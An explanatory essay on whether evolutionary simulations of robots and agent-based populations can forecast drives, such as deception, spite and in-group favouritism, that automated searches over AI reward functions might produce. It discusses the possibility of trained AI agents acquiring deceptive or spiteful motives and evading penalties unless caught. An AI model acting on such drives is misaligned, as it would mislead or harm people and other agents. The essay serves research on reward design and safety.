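# How well evolutionary simulations predict the drives that AI meta-learning will find

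## Reward functions, outer loops and simulated evolution

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. A rule called the reward function turns the outcome of each action into a number, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. For a board game, the reward function can be as short as plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. For a simulated animal, it might have parts for food, injury, novelty and company. A drive is a part of the reward function that makes the agent seek or avoid some kind of event for its own sake.

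People write most reward functions by hand. A smaller line of research instead uses a second, slower search, which tries many reward functions and keeps the ones whose agents do well. This is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer process improves some part of the learning process itself. It resembles natural selection, which produced the hunger and pain that animals are born with. Animals then learn, within one life, where the food is and what hurts.

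This similarity has drawn AI researchers to older work by biologists and roboticists, who have long simulated populations whose members compete, copy themselves and mutate. Some of those populations have evolved deception, behaviour that harms both the actor and its neighbours, or a habit of helping only those who carry the right group marker. If selection produces such behaviours in a simulation, an automated search over the reward functions of AI systems might produce them too. The strength of this inference depends on how similar the two processes are.

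### One loop inside another

Suppose an agent lives on a grid where food grows in patches and other foragers roam about. At each step its reward is

$$r = w_{\text{food}} \times (\text{items eaten}) + w_{\text{others}} \times (\text{agents in view}).$$

With weights of 1 and −0.2, a step on which the agent eats one item in sight of three others gives a reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. At first the agent moves more or less at random. Over thousands of steps it shifts towards the moves that brought higher reward, until it has a stable way of foraging. This learning is the inner loop, and the two weights stay fixed throughout.

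The outer loop changes the weights. An engineer first chooses the outer-loop objective, a score for ranking the candidates, such as the number of items an agent eats in its lifetime. The search then trains a fresh agent under each of several pairs of weights. In an invented example, the agent with weights (1, 0) eats 120 items. The agent with (1, 0.2) eats only 95, because it follows the others to patches they have already stripped. The agent with (1, −0.2) keeps away from the others and eats 140. The search drops the two losing pairs, makes a few variants close to (1, −0.2), and trains again.

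The objective includes no term for other agents, but the winning reward function gives them a negative weight, so an agent that learns under it has a reason to avoid them even where food is plentiful. If food had been hard to spot and a crowd had been the best sign of it, the same objective could have favoured a positive weight and produced agents that seek company.

### The search as an optimisation

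Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave this nested search a general form. In slightly altered notation it reads

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, e \rangle} \big[ F(h) \big].$$

An agent $A$ with reward function $r$ learns for a lifetime in an environment $e$. The history $h$ records what the agent observes and does, and $F$ maps that history to one number. Singh and colleagues call $F$ fitness, the biologist's word for an organism's success in leaving descendants; an engineer would call it the outer-loop objective. The optimal reward function $r^*_A$ is the member of the search space $R_A$ with the highest average $F(h)$ over many lifetimes and over environments drawn from the distribution $P$.

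The agent learns only from $r$, never from $F$. Singh and colleagues require the search space to include the direct translation, $r = F$, so the best reward function can never do worse on the objective than the objective used as a reward. It can do better, because real learners are limited and lifetimes are short, and an agent may learn faster if it is also rewarded for useful intermediate steps. In their grid world, the best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating the food inside. The outer loop would find no drives beyond the objective itself if the direct translation were always best.

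The subscript $A$ indicates that the best reward function is specific to one learner. A different learner in the same environments may need a different one. A search can also only find reward functions in its search space, so selection over weights for food and company will not produce curiosity, however long it runs.

### Four ways to run the search

Singh and colleagues tested candidate reward functions across a coarse grid of parameter values. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows, and researchers now have four main alternatives.

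Evolution by mutation and selection is the oldest of these methods. The search keeps a population of reward functions, trains agents under them, copies the reward functions whose agents score well and makes small random changes to the copies. It needs no information except the score. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) ran such a search at DeepMind with a population of 50 agents. Their reward function was a tiny neural network, and a mutation moved one of its parameters up or down by 0.1.

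Another method improves the reward function with calculus instead of random search. If an agent learns through many small, smooth updates, researchers can calculate how a slight change in the reward function would have altered those updates, and therefore the final score. This calculation gives a gradient, which shows how to change the reward function to raise the score. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) derived such a gradient for agents that learn by trial and error; the most practical earlier work had dealt with agents that plan ahead using a model of their world. Zheng, Oh and colleagues extended the idea to whole lifetimes in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019). A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, too many to trace back through, so they cut the calculation off after a fixed number and trained a second network to estimate the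 score still to come.

Language models have opened a third route, because a reward function is also a piece of code. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, treats Eureka as the standard example. Eureka's language model reads the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, then writes a reward function. After training, the model reads a summary of the training statistics and revises its code. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. *EvoNav* (2026) applies a similar cycle to robot navigation. Its language model writes a population of short Python functions, each of which returns one number per frame, and selection determines which of them the model works on next. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to the learning rule instead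 of the reward, so each candidate is a complete algorithm.

In most such systems the language model stays frozen, and a candidate's score only affects which code survives or what goes back into the prompt. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) also trains the model that proposes candidates. This proposer has half a billion parameters and writes arithmetic formulas that combine ready-made quantities, such as whether the task succeeded and how good the agent's early, middle and late steps were. Each formula is used to train one inner agent, and that agent's success rate on held-out tasks is the proposer's reward, so the outer loop is itself reinforcement learning. In a text-based household simulator, agents trained on the formula that the search found succeeded 65.0% of the time on two kinds of task they had never practised, compared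 with 29.7% for agents rewarded only for completing the task. Here too the most useful reward function differed from the objective, though none of the available quantities involved other agents.

### Agent-based models and evolutionary robotics

The evidence for evolved deception, spite and favouritism comes mostly from a different kind of simulation, the evolutionary agent-based model. An agent-based model is a program that tracks many individuals, each following a short rule, and records what the population does as a whole. In the evolutionary kind, agents inherit their rules. An agent might have a colour and two instructions: whether to help a neighbour of its own colour, and whether to help a neighbour of any other colour. That gives four possible strategies for each colour. Helping lowers the helper's score a little and raises the neighbour's by more. In each round the agents interact,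 and those with higher scores leave more copies of themselves, with an occasional random change to the colour or the instructions. After thousands of rounds, the researcher counts which strategies have spread.

Such agents do not learn, so each one responds to a given colour the same way every time. They have no reward function, only a payoff that determines how often the program copies them. Researchers keep the agents simple so that they can run the model thousands of times and see which assumption produces which outcome. Some recent work gives up this simplicity. *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as the agents in its simulated population.

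In evolutionary robotics, experimenters breed controllers, the programs that connect a robot's sensors to its motors. A controller is typically a small neural network, and its genome is the list of its connection strengths. The experimenters start with random genomes, let each robot run for a fixed time in a simulator or a real arena, and score it, for instance by how long it stays near food. They then recombine and mutate the high-scoring genomes to produce the next generation. If the robots carry lights that other robots can see, selection can also shape when they switch the lights on, so honest or deceptive signalling can evolve without anyone programming it.

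A robot of this kind senses and moves, so its behaviour is much richer than that of an agent with two instructions. But in the plain version of the method, its network does not change while it runs. Both kinds of simulation therefore have a single loop, which selects behaviour or the wiring that directly produces it. Reward search has an outer loop that selects the reward function and an inner loop in which an agent learns its behaviour under that function. Wang and colleagues' experiment falls between these simulations and reward search. It has a population, a social world and reward functions that evolve, which makes it unusually valuable as evidence.

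### Who has a stake in the answer

Steven Byrnes makes the broadest case for caring about reward functions in *We need a field of reward function design*. He says he belongs to a small group of researchers who expect AI to return from language models to reinforcement-learning agents, and who see such agents as a possible path to human-level general intelligence. The reward function is a tiny share of such an agent's code but has a large effect on what the agent ends up doing. Flipping its sign in a program that learns board games makes the program expert at losing. Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. He finds the same imbalance in neuroscience, where most AI-minded researchers study how the brain learns from reward and almost none study the innate drives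 that supply it.

Byrnes fears that a powerful agent with the wrong reward function would be indifferent to whether people live or die. Nobody knows what the right one is, and the obvious candidates have flaws. A penalty for bad behaviour, for example, only takes effect when the agent gets caught. He proposes studying the human brain's reward function, which leads to compassion and to following norms, "at least, sometimes". An account of how it does so might give engineers a starting point. He has hypotheses about the mechanism but says they still need much more experimental data. He wants engineers to design the reward function deliberately, with biology as a source of ideas.

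Wang and colleagues proposed to use evolution for some of that design work. Earlier attempts to make learning agents cooperate had included a hand-written social motive from behavioural economics, and they wanted to evolve the motive instead. Their agents collect apples in a shared world. Each agent's reward is its own apple reward plus a term that the small neural network computes from the recent or expected rewards of all the players, similar to the weight on other agents in the foraging example above. Evolutionary theory led them to expect no altruism from individuals who meet at random, so they structured who played with whom and what the search scored.

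Other groups hope to get cooperation from rich social worlds without evolving the reward function. Softmax's mission statement, *scaling alignment*, describes what it calls organic alignment, in which agents that depend on one another adopt their group's flourishing as a shared goal, much as cells do in a body. Softmax trains small groups of agents in simple game worlds and hopes to scale up until the agents can align with humans in the same way. Bloomin's *Metta Learning* describes a related approach that borrows from kin selection, the theory that evolution can favour helping relatives, even when this harms the helper, because relatives share genes. In the open-source project Metta AI, agents on a grid gather resources, attack and shield themselves, and the kinship schemes range from random scores for each pair of agents to teams and clans. *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula* gives every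 agent a genotype and rewards it for the success of its genes wherever they occur, including in other agents. In these kinship designs, a person chose the rule that relatives share reward, so the designs don't test whether an outer loop would find that rule on its own.

Researchers who study conflict between AI systems are more worried about similar worlds. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) define a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what other agents want. This includes wanting someone to suffer for what they did, but not punishing them in order to deter them. They worry that training could select for such a motive, for instance by ranking agents against one another, and that a spiteful AI would be more willing to risk a ruinous conflict because the other side's losses would make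 the fight seem less bad to it. They think spite towards outsiders could arise when agents learn or evolve in groups with something like relatedness, and either resources are scarce or selection depends on how groups compare. A game with clans, kinship scores and theft comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, although its builders hope it will teach cooperation.

Macé and colleagues are tentative about this view. They say it is very unclear how an AI's eventual goals relate to the environments it trained in, and they are not confident that anyone could reduce spite in a system whose alignment had failed. They would change how much weight they give the problem if they saw evidence that developers were likely, or unlikely, to train AI systems under conditions that favour spite.

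## What external validity requires of a simulation

A simulation can show which conditions favour spite among its agents under its rules. External validity is the degree to which a result from one setting holds in another, in this case whether the same conditions would favour spite in AI training.

External validity requires internal validity, which means that a result came about in the original setting for the reason the researcher gives. Suppose a programming error gave food to every robot that flashed a light near a rival. Flashing would spread and might look like deception, even though competition did not cause it. Repeated runs and control populations help to rule out such mistakes. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) bred comparison groups whose signalling lights did not work, to measure how signalling affected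 the robots' success at finding food.

Roboticists have a separate worry called the reality gap. A simulator never gets friction, lighting and sensor noise exactly right, and a controller evolved in it may depend on the errors and fail on a physical robot. Floreano and colleagues loaded an evolved genome into real robots, which then behaved as the simulated ones had. This is good evidence about the simulator's physics but hardly evidence about AI training, because the controller had finished evolving before it reached the hardware. It had evolved over hundreds of generations in a population that foraged in groups of ten, whereas an outer loop might instead train one agent alone and score it on how well it navigates a building. A controller can therefore work perfectly on a physical robot even if the conditions it evolved in have no counterpart in AI training. And if it fails there because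 the robot's wheels slip, the finding about which populations evolve deceptive signals might still apply to AI training.

Barbara Webb built robot crickets to test ideas about how real ones find a singing mate. Her paper *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?* (2001) lists seven dimensions along which such models differ, including how well the model's behaviour matches the animal's, how accurately its internal mechanism does, and the medium in which the model runs. A model can do well on one dimension and badly on another. A physical robot is a more realistic medium than a program for modelling a cricket, but this advantage mostly disappears if the target is itself software. For AI training, the mechanism matters more, particularly whether the simulation reproduces how an outer loop chooses between reward functions.

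### Four claims and the evidence for each

The weakest claim is that a drive can arise at all. One sound run is enough to establish it, because the claim doesn't specify when or how often the drive arises. For example, a single population of robots that evolves misleading signals under selection for finding food disproves the claim that such selection can never produce them. But the drive itself has to appear in the run. If the robots have no reward function, the run can show that deceptive behaviour evolves, but not whether a deceptive drive does.

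A researcher may also claim that changing some condition raises or lowers the chance that the drive evolves. Testing this requires evolving several independent populations under each version of the condition while keeping everything else the same. One comparison may not be enough, since conditions interact. Among Floreano and colleagues' robots, scoring individuals instead of groups led to misleading signals when the robots were unrelated, but not when they were clones. Someone who had studied only clones would have concluded that this choice made no difference to deception.

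Claims about a numerical threshold need more. They require a fine sweep of values in the simulation, and they also require the numbers to mean the same thing elsewhere. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, examines how economists carry results from one population to another, and a formula from that work shows the difficulty. When a second variable $W$ alters the effect of $X$ on an outcome $Y$, the simplest case is

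$$\frac{\Delta Y}{\Delta X} = \beta + \gamma W.$$

Let $X$ be a switch from scoring groups to scoring individuals, $Y$ the amount of deception, and $W$ relatedness, which measures how much more likely two interacting agents are to share inherited parameters than two drawn at random. Suppose the effect of $X$ on $Y$ is $\beta + \gamma W$. In an invented simulation, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$, so the switch increases deception whenever relatedness is below 0.5. If $\beta$ were the same in AI training but $\gamma$ were −1.25, the claim that relatedness reduces the effect would still hold, but the threshold would rise to 0.8. At a relatedness of 0.6, the simulation would predict less deception after the switch, but the AI agents would show more.

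The most demanding claim is about how often the drive will arise. Write $D$ for the event that an outer loop finds the drive and $s$ for a training set-up. Then

$$\Pr(D) = \sum_s \Pr(s)\,\Pr(D \mid s).$$

Simulations can inform the second factor, the chance of the drive under a given set-up. The first factor, the share of outer loops that will use that set-up, depends on what engineers decide to build. Suppose a drive appears in 90% of runs that score individuals and 10% of runs that score groups. If 5% of real outer loops score individuals and the rest score groups, the overall frequency is 14%. If 80% score individuals, it is 74%. Rerunning the simulation can't determine which figure is right. A forecaster needs a distribution over realistic training set-ups. The modeller's selection of cases is a poor substitute, because modellers choose conditions to learn about a mechanism and give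 common and rare ones equal space.

The distribution may also change in response to the forecast. If developers expect individual scoring to produce deception, they can score groups instead, and the published frequency will no longer describe what they do.

### The inference in five premises

Suppose selection produced deception in a simulation, and someone concludes that an outer loop will find a deceptive drive. The argument needs five premises to connect the two:

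1. The simulated result is robust, so it survives reasonable changes to the simulation's parameters and modelling choices.
2. The population structure matches. Agents in AI training meet, compete and succeed or fail together in the same pattern as the simulated agents, at least in the respects that made deception pay.
3. The scoring matches, so that the outer-loop objective favours the same consequences of deception that fitness favoured in the simulation.
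4. Selection favoured a drive, meaning a reward for deceiving others, and not only deceptive behaviour.
5. The result survives the change to larger learners and to the search spaces that engineers use.

The four kinds of claim need these premises in different strengths.

| Claim about outer loops | Robustness | Structure | Scoring | Drive | Larger learners and search spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
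| The drive can arise | One sound run | One feasible set-up matches | One feasible set-up matches | Required | One feasible search can reach the drive |
| A condition raises or lowers it | Direction is stable | The condition has a counterpart | Direction is the same | Required | Direction is stable |
| It arises above a threshold | The number is stable | Matches in the same units | Matches in the same units | Required | The number is stable |
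| It arises with a given frequency | Holds over the realistic range | Known share of set-ups match | Known share of set-ups match | Required | Holds for the systems in use |

The premise about drives applies fully to every row. An agent rewarded only for food may learn to mislead its rivals when that brings food and stop when it doesn't. A deceptive drive would give the agent a reason to mislead others even after the incentives had gone. If the simulation has a counterpart only for the behaviour that depends on incentives, then even a perfect match on everything else supports only a forecast about deceptive behaviour under certain incentives.

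A simulation's structure and scoring need not match real meta-learning closely to show that a drive is possible. Engineers only have to be able to build an outer loop like the simulation, whether or not anyone plans to. That claim is easy to support but rather uninformative, because someone could make almost any drive possible by writing an objective that rewards it. Most of the practical interest is in the direction and frequency of drives. A rough match may be enough to predict direction, but it won't be enough to predict frequency.

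The uncertainty in the premises also compounds. A person who gave each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all five together a chance of about 33%. If a premise fails, the simulation no longer supports the conclusion, but an outer loop might still find a deceptive drive by a route that no simulation has explored. The 33% is therefore not the probability that an outer loop finds such a drive.

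### When several models agree

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) gave a well-known defence of simple models that bears on the robustness premise. He argued that a biologist cannot make one model as general, realistic and precise as possible at once. Every manageable model contains false simplifications, and it is often unclear whether a result comes from them or from the biology. He therefore proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. Similar results would suggest that the shared assumption, rather than any one model's simplifications, produces them.

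Levins also gave an example of a theorem that he considered too fragile to assert as a biological fact. It concerns a population of size $x$ that grows according to $dx/dt = rx(K-x)/K$, where $K$ is the number of individuals the environment can support. Theorists had derived from this equation, and from a model with many predators and prey, that a high growth rate $r$ leads to a smaller average population. Adding a term $-px$ for losses to outside predators can reverse the result, because the population then settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which increases with $r$.

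Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turned the method into four steps. The modeller looks for a result shared by a varied group of models, finds the common structure that produces it, interprets the mathematics as a description of real things, and then checks which disturbances break the link. His example is a pesticide that kills both a pest and the predators that eat it. In the simplest model, the ratio of average predator numbers to average prey numbers is

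$$\rho = \frac{rb}{m},$$

where $r$ is the prey's growth rate, $b$ the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and $m$ the predators' death rate. The pesticide lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so the ratio falls and the pest gains on its predators. If the environment can only support $K$ prey, and $a$ is the capture rate, the ratio becomes

$$\rho = \frac{rb}{m}\left(1 - \frac{m}{abK}\right),$$

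which the pesticide also lowers. The endless regular cycles of the simplest model disappear under the same change, so they are not robust.

The modeller ends up with a conditional statement that, other things being equal, the result follows if the common structure is present. For deception, the statement might be that if unrelated agents compete for the same food, respond to one another's signals, and leave copies according to how much food they each get, then selection favours signals that mislead. The "if" clause contains the matches in structure and scoring that the five-premise argument requires. Establishing the conditional does not show whether those matches hold in AI training.

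Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models is no evidence about the world. If a theorist knows that at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. If all the models are false, or if the theorist can't tell, nothing follows from their agreement. As Weisberg develops it, this objection looks fatal, since modellers turn to robustness, meaning agreement among models, only because every model they have is idealised and so strictly false. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, recalls that Orzack and Sober also concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

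In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) denied that models divide neatly into true and false ones. Each model has a core $C$, which the modeller believes or wants to test, and a variable part $V_i$ added for convenience. If $C$ together with each admissible $V_i$ implies a result $R$, then $C$ implies $R$ by itself. If the alternatives examined cover only part of the admissible range, the modeller can be more confident that $C$ implies $R$ when that part is wider. Observation plays a role both in choosing the core and in testing the prediction.

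Weisberg concedes more to the critics. He thinks agreement among models only identifies the conditional statement. Support for that statement comes from earlier evidence that this kind of mathematics can represent this kind of system, which he calls low-level confirmation. To apply the statement to a particular case, a researcher must still show that the common structure is present and that no other cause overrides it. Harris records that philosophers remain divided over whether robustness can confirm anything.

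Levins's reply seems right about the purpose of robustness, and it also points to a weakness in the evidence on evolved deception. A hundred agent-based models might differ in payoffs, mutation rate and grid size and still produce the same result. But if none of their agents learns, these models can't show that the result would hold for agents that do. Adding one model in which agents learn from evolved reward functions, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, would widen the range more than adding another hundred without learning.

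Low-level confirmation may not carry over either. Biologists have grounds to trust equations of selection for organisms that inherit genes and compete to reproduce, but an outer loop that adjusts one reward function along a gradient has no competing variants for those equations to describe. In *Robust!*, Houkes and Vaesen (2012) doubt that robustness analysis has much value for judging models. Their example is a similar transfer, the use of predator–prey equations to model the spread of new technologies.

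### Tracing the process in both settings

Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) begins with the problem that robustness leaves open. To apply a result from rats to people, a researcher needs to know that the relevant mechanism is the same in both. But a researcher who already knew the whole mechanism in people would not need to study rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

One way to extrapolate is to assume that a result transfers unless there is a reason to think otherwise, which Steel calls simple induction. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, points out that this oddly makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about the two settings. Someone who expects AI systems to evolve deception because robots did, and because nobody has demonstrated a relevant difference, is using simple induction.

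Steel's alternative is comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the chain of causes in the model, then compares it with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. His main case is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, so it was unclear which animal better predicted its effect on people. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Biochemists found that mice detoxify the poison very effectively at a late stage of metabolism, while rats and humans do not. This showed that the rat was the better model for humans, without anyone having to trace the whole process in a living person.

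The most useful place to compare is a bottleneck near the end of the chain, through which every effect must pass. If the cause still makes a difference there, any dissimilarities further up did not block it. An outer loop that works by selection has a chain of roughly this form:

reward function → learned behaviour → responses of other agents → score → copies in the next round

In this outer loop, selection can favour a deceptive drive only through its effect on the score. Engineers could therefore add a small reward for misleading others to a candidate by hand, train agents with and without it, and compare their scores. If the drive brings no advantage, the loop would not select for it, whatever happened among robots. If it does bring one, selection would tend to preserve the drive once the search had found it. The test would be less complete for a search in which a language model writes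 the candidates, because the model might include a social term before any score has favoured one, simply because it was trained on similar code.

Khosrowi doubts that process tracing helps with most forecasts. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed to the poison and some had cancer, so researchers were attributing an observed effect to a cause. He calls this attributive extrapolation. Predictive extrapolation concerns an intervention that nobody in the target population has experienced. For example, free bed nets may reduce malaria in one region because people sleep under them, while people in another region might use them for fishing. If nobody has handed out nets in the second region, there are no statistics on how people there use them. A trial there would measure the nets' effect on malaria directly, which would make the first region's result redundant.

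Forecasts about future outer loops are predictive in this sense. Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ: how much of some variable each contains, how strongly that variable acts, and whether the causal path exists at all. Checking whether the path exists would settle many cases here without statistics. For example, if an outer loop trains each agent alone, an agent has no others to mislead, so there is no causal path from misleading others to a higher score.

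His suggestions for the bed nets also have counterparts in AI. Researchers can test part of the mechanism in isolation, for instance by exposing local mosquitoes to the insecticide. The test with a hand-written drive is an experiment of this kind. Researchers can also ask people with local knowledge what they would do with a net. Similarly, developers could report whether they plan to train agents together and how they mean to score them, which would be direct evidence about structure and scoring. Such reports can be overconfident or self-serving, and plans change, but they provide information that evolving robots cannot.

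Engineers who test their own system do move back towards the circle, in which justifying the simulation means studying the system so closely that they no longer need the simulation. The closer the trial is to the final training set-up, the less the simulation adds, and if a full-scale trial found a deceptive drive, the robot results would no longer matter for that system. The simulation is most useful earlier, when it can help engineers choose which drive to write in and which conditions to vary, because there are far more combinations than anyone could train.

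### Credible worlds

The economist Robert Sugden offered a more permissive account in 2000. He saw abstract models as imaginary worlds rather than simplified descriptions of the real one. The modeller constructs such a world, sees what happens there, and reasons by induction from it to ours. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, on which counters of two colours move when too few neighbours share their colour. Even mild preferences produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. Sugden thought that a reader could learn something about real cities from the checkerboard if the imagined world was credible, meaning that it could have been real.

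The inference from the model world to the real world depends on what Sugden calls "some significant similarity" between them, a phrase that Hoyningen-Huene (2018) singles out in *Sugden on Economic Models*. To be credible, a model must be internally consistent, and its assumptions must also fit what people know about causes in the real world, according to a passage by Sugden quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*.

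This account describes fairly well how people react to evolved deception. A population of robots that compete for food and mislead one another is easy to believe in, but much of its credibility comes from animals. Readers know that animals compete for food and sometimes deceive rivals, so the robot world seems to them like one that could have been real. They may carry that impression over to AI training without checking whether agents there compete for anything. Credibility is also a matter of judgement and has no scale, so it can lend some support to the claim that a drive could arise, and perhaps to a claim about direction, but it can't be used to derive a threshold or a frequency.

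A simulation can be worth running even if it doesn't support a forecast. Sugden's later paper, *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, acknowledges that many modellers see their work as conceptual exploration, which may eventually help explain something real. Levins described a similar use when he wrote that modellers often begin with very simple assumptions if they only want to show that a common-sense expectation can fail.

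An engineer can read an outer loop's code to see which agents meet, what the objective counts, and whether the search copies individuals or groups, so a simulation of the loop can be checked against those rules instead of being judged by whether it seems credible. Economists can't inspect the rules by which a city's residents choose where to live.

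## Sensitivity to parameters and modelling choices

The first of the five premises is that the simulated result is robust. Modellers test this by changing the simulation and rerunning it, and whether the result holds depends on what they change.

The easiest things to change in a model are its parameters, which are numbers such as the mutation rate or the fitness an individual loses by helping another. A modeller can halve and double each one to see whether the result holds, though changing them one at a time can miss interactions.

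Structural choices are harder to test because they are rules, with no natural range to sweep. Agents may act in turn or all at once. Two agents with equal scores may both survive, or the program may choose one at random. The modeller also decides which strategies an agent can have. Published descriptions leave out some of these choices. *Prospects and Pitfalls of Statistical Testing* describes an attempt to rebuild the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma model. Several of the rebuilt versions behaved much like the original, but in statistical tests their numbers only partly matched, which suggested undocumented assumptions. Further tests on the order and timing of events showed that it is important to document them.

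Every run also depends on chance. A starting number, the seed, determines the random events, so two runs with the same parameters and rules but different seeds can end differently. No seed is more realistic than another, so if the outcome changes with the seed, the model's result is how often each outcome occurs across seeds. A few runs estimate that frequency poorly. For example, an outcome with a 10% chance per run needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

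How closely a second version of a model should match the first depends on the claim. *Making Models Match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) describes three standards from earlier work. Numerical identity means both versions produce exactly the same numbers. Distributional equivalence means their outputs are statistically similar. Relational alignment requires only that an input that raises an output in one version also raises it in the other. Relational alignment is enough to support a claim that some condition makes a drive more likely, but a claim about a threshold or a frequency needs at least distributional equivalence. Wilensky and Rand aimed for distributional equivalence when they rebuilt a well-known model of ethnocentrism in a different programming language, with some different algorithms.

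### Ethnocentrism on a grid

Hammond and Axelrod built that model and published their main results in 2006. The world is a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around, so every cell has four neighbours, and each cell holds at most one agent. Each agent has one of four visible tags and one of four strategies. Ethnocentric agents help only those who share their tag, humanitarian agents help everyone, selfish agents help nobody, and traitorous agents help only those with other tags.

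At the start of each cycle, one agent with random traits arrives in an empty cell. Every agent then has a 12% chance of reproducing. Each act of helping a neighbour lowers that chance by one percentage point, and each act of help received raises it by three. The agents try to reproduce in random order, and each one that succeeds places a copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell. Each of the copy's traits has a 0.5% chance of mutating. Finally, each agent has a 10% chance of dying.

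In Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, the population averaged 75% ethnocentric, 15% humanitarian, 8% selfish and 2% traitorous over the last 100 of 2,000 cycles. These shares hardly changed when they halved and doubled the main parameters, including the size of the grid, the number of cycles, the number of tags and the cost of helping. Their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by refusing to help, but both do better if both help than if neither does. Ethnocentrism also dominates under the payoffs of other competitive games.

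Ethnocentric agents gain their advantage where groups meet. Suppose an ethnocentric agent and a humanitarian one, with different tags, meet at a border, each with two neighbours from its own group and two from the other. Exchanging help with its own group raises each agent's chance of reproducing from 12% to 16%. The ethnocentric agent gains another six points because two humanitarians help it and it doesn't help them, so its chance is 22%. The humanitarian loses two points by helping two ethnocentrics and gets no help in return, so its chance is 14%.

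There are few such borders while the grid is mostly empty. In a set of 50 runs, the grid filled up around cycle 300, and ethnocentric agents took a decisive lead at about the same time. Before that, humanitarians clearly led for a while in 16 runs, ethnocentric agents led from early on in another 16, and 18 had no clear leader. All 50 ended up strongly ethnocentric. When the first 20 arrivals were all humanitarian, humanitarians gained an early advantage but still lost. Adding the same 20 after cycle 100 made almost no difference. The random seed therefore affects which strategy leads early but not the final result, though a modeller who stopped at cycle 200 would probably have reported that either strategy can win.

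The strategies the model allows matter far more. The table shows the average number of agents of each type near the end of 2,000 cycles, over ten runs for each set of allowed strategies.

| Strategies allowed | Ethnocentric | Humanitarian | Selfish | Traitorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1,183 | 229 | 123 | 47 |
| All but ethnocentric | – | 1,368 | 115 | 150 |
| All but humanitarian | 1,395 | – | 139 | 32 |
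| Humanitarian and selfish | – | 1,517 | 143 | – |
| Ethnocentric and selfish | 1,414 | – | 157 | – |

Without ethnocentric agents, humanitarians take over almost as completely as ethnocentric agents do without humanitarians. Humanitarians lose in the full model only because ethnocentric agents in other groups can accept their help without returning it. A modeller who left out ethnocentric agents would have concluded that evolution favours helping everyone, and halving or doubling the model's parameters would not have revealed the mistake. An outer loop can also miss ethnocentrism if its reward functions take no input that distinguishes one group from another.

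Hammond and Axelrod also made the stronger claim that cooperation among neighbours survives because of favouritism. But when Bausch (2015) removed the groups from the model in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, more cooperation evolved. In the table, when only humanitarian and selfish agents exist, tags affect nobody's behaviour, yet humanitarians outnumber selfish agents by more than ten to one. Offspring stay next to their parents, so humanitarians mostly help relatives, and this seems to be enough to sustain helping without favouritism.

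Bausch turned the model's geographical assumptions into adjustable parameters and found that Hammond and Axelrod's results were sensitive to them. This is consistent with mathematical models that have no geography, where ethnocentrism evolves only if there are many tags and mutation follows fairly restrictive rules. Favouritism is therefore robust to the random seed and to most of the model's numerical settings, but not to the decision to put the agents on a grid.

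### Agents that had to help their copies

Selfish agents on Hammond and Axelrod's grid can refuse to help their own group, but in an earlier model by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), no agent could refuse another with an identical tag. Each of the model's 100 agents has a tag between 0 and 1 and a number called its tolerance. In every generation, each agent meets a few others at random and donates to those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. Each donation lowers the donor's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. The program then compares each agent with another chosen at random and copies the one with the higher score. With three meetings per generation, agents donated at 73.6% of meetings. Riolo and colleagues concluded that similarity can establish cooperation even if agents never reciprocate.

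In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) wrote two independent versions of the model, which agreed with each other but not with the original. With two meetings per generation, agents donated 42.6% of the time in the new versions, compared with 4.3% in the published results. The published description had omitted the rule for ties between two agents, and Edmonds and Hales had chosen between them at random. When they instead kept the agent whose place was up for replacement, the donation rate fell to 4.4%. The tie rule made almost no difference with three or more meetings, so testing only those settings would not have revealed the problem.

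Ties are common when agents meet rarely, because many of them score zero. Random tie-breaking sometimes replaces one of two tied agents with a copy of the other, so groups with identical tags can build up by chance before anyone has donated. If each tied agent keeps its place, the tags stay different and no agent meets a partner whose tag is similar enough to trigger a donation. This is probably why the tie-breaking rule, which looks like a programming detail, changed the donation rate tenfold.

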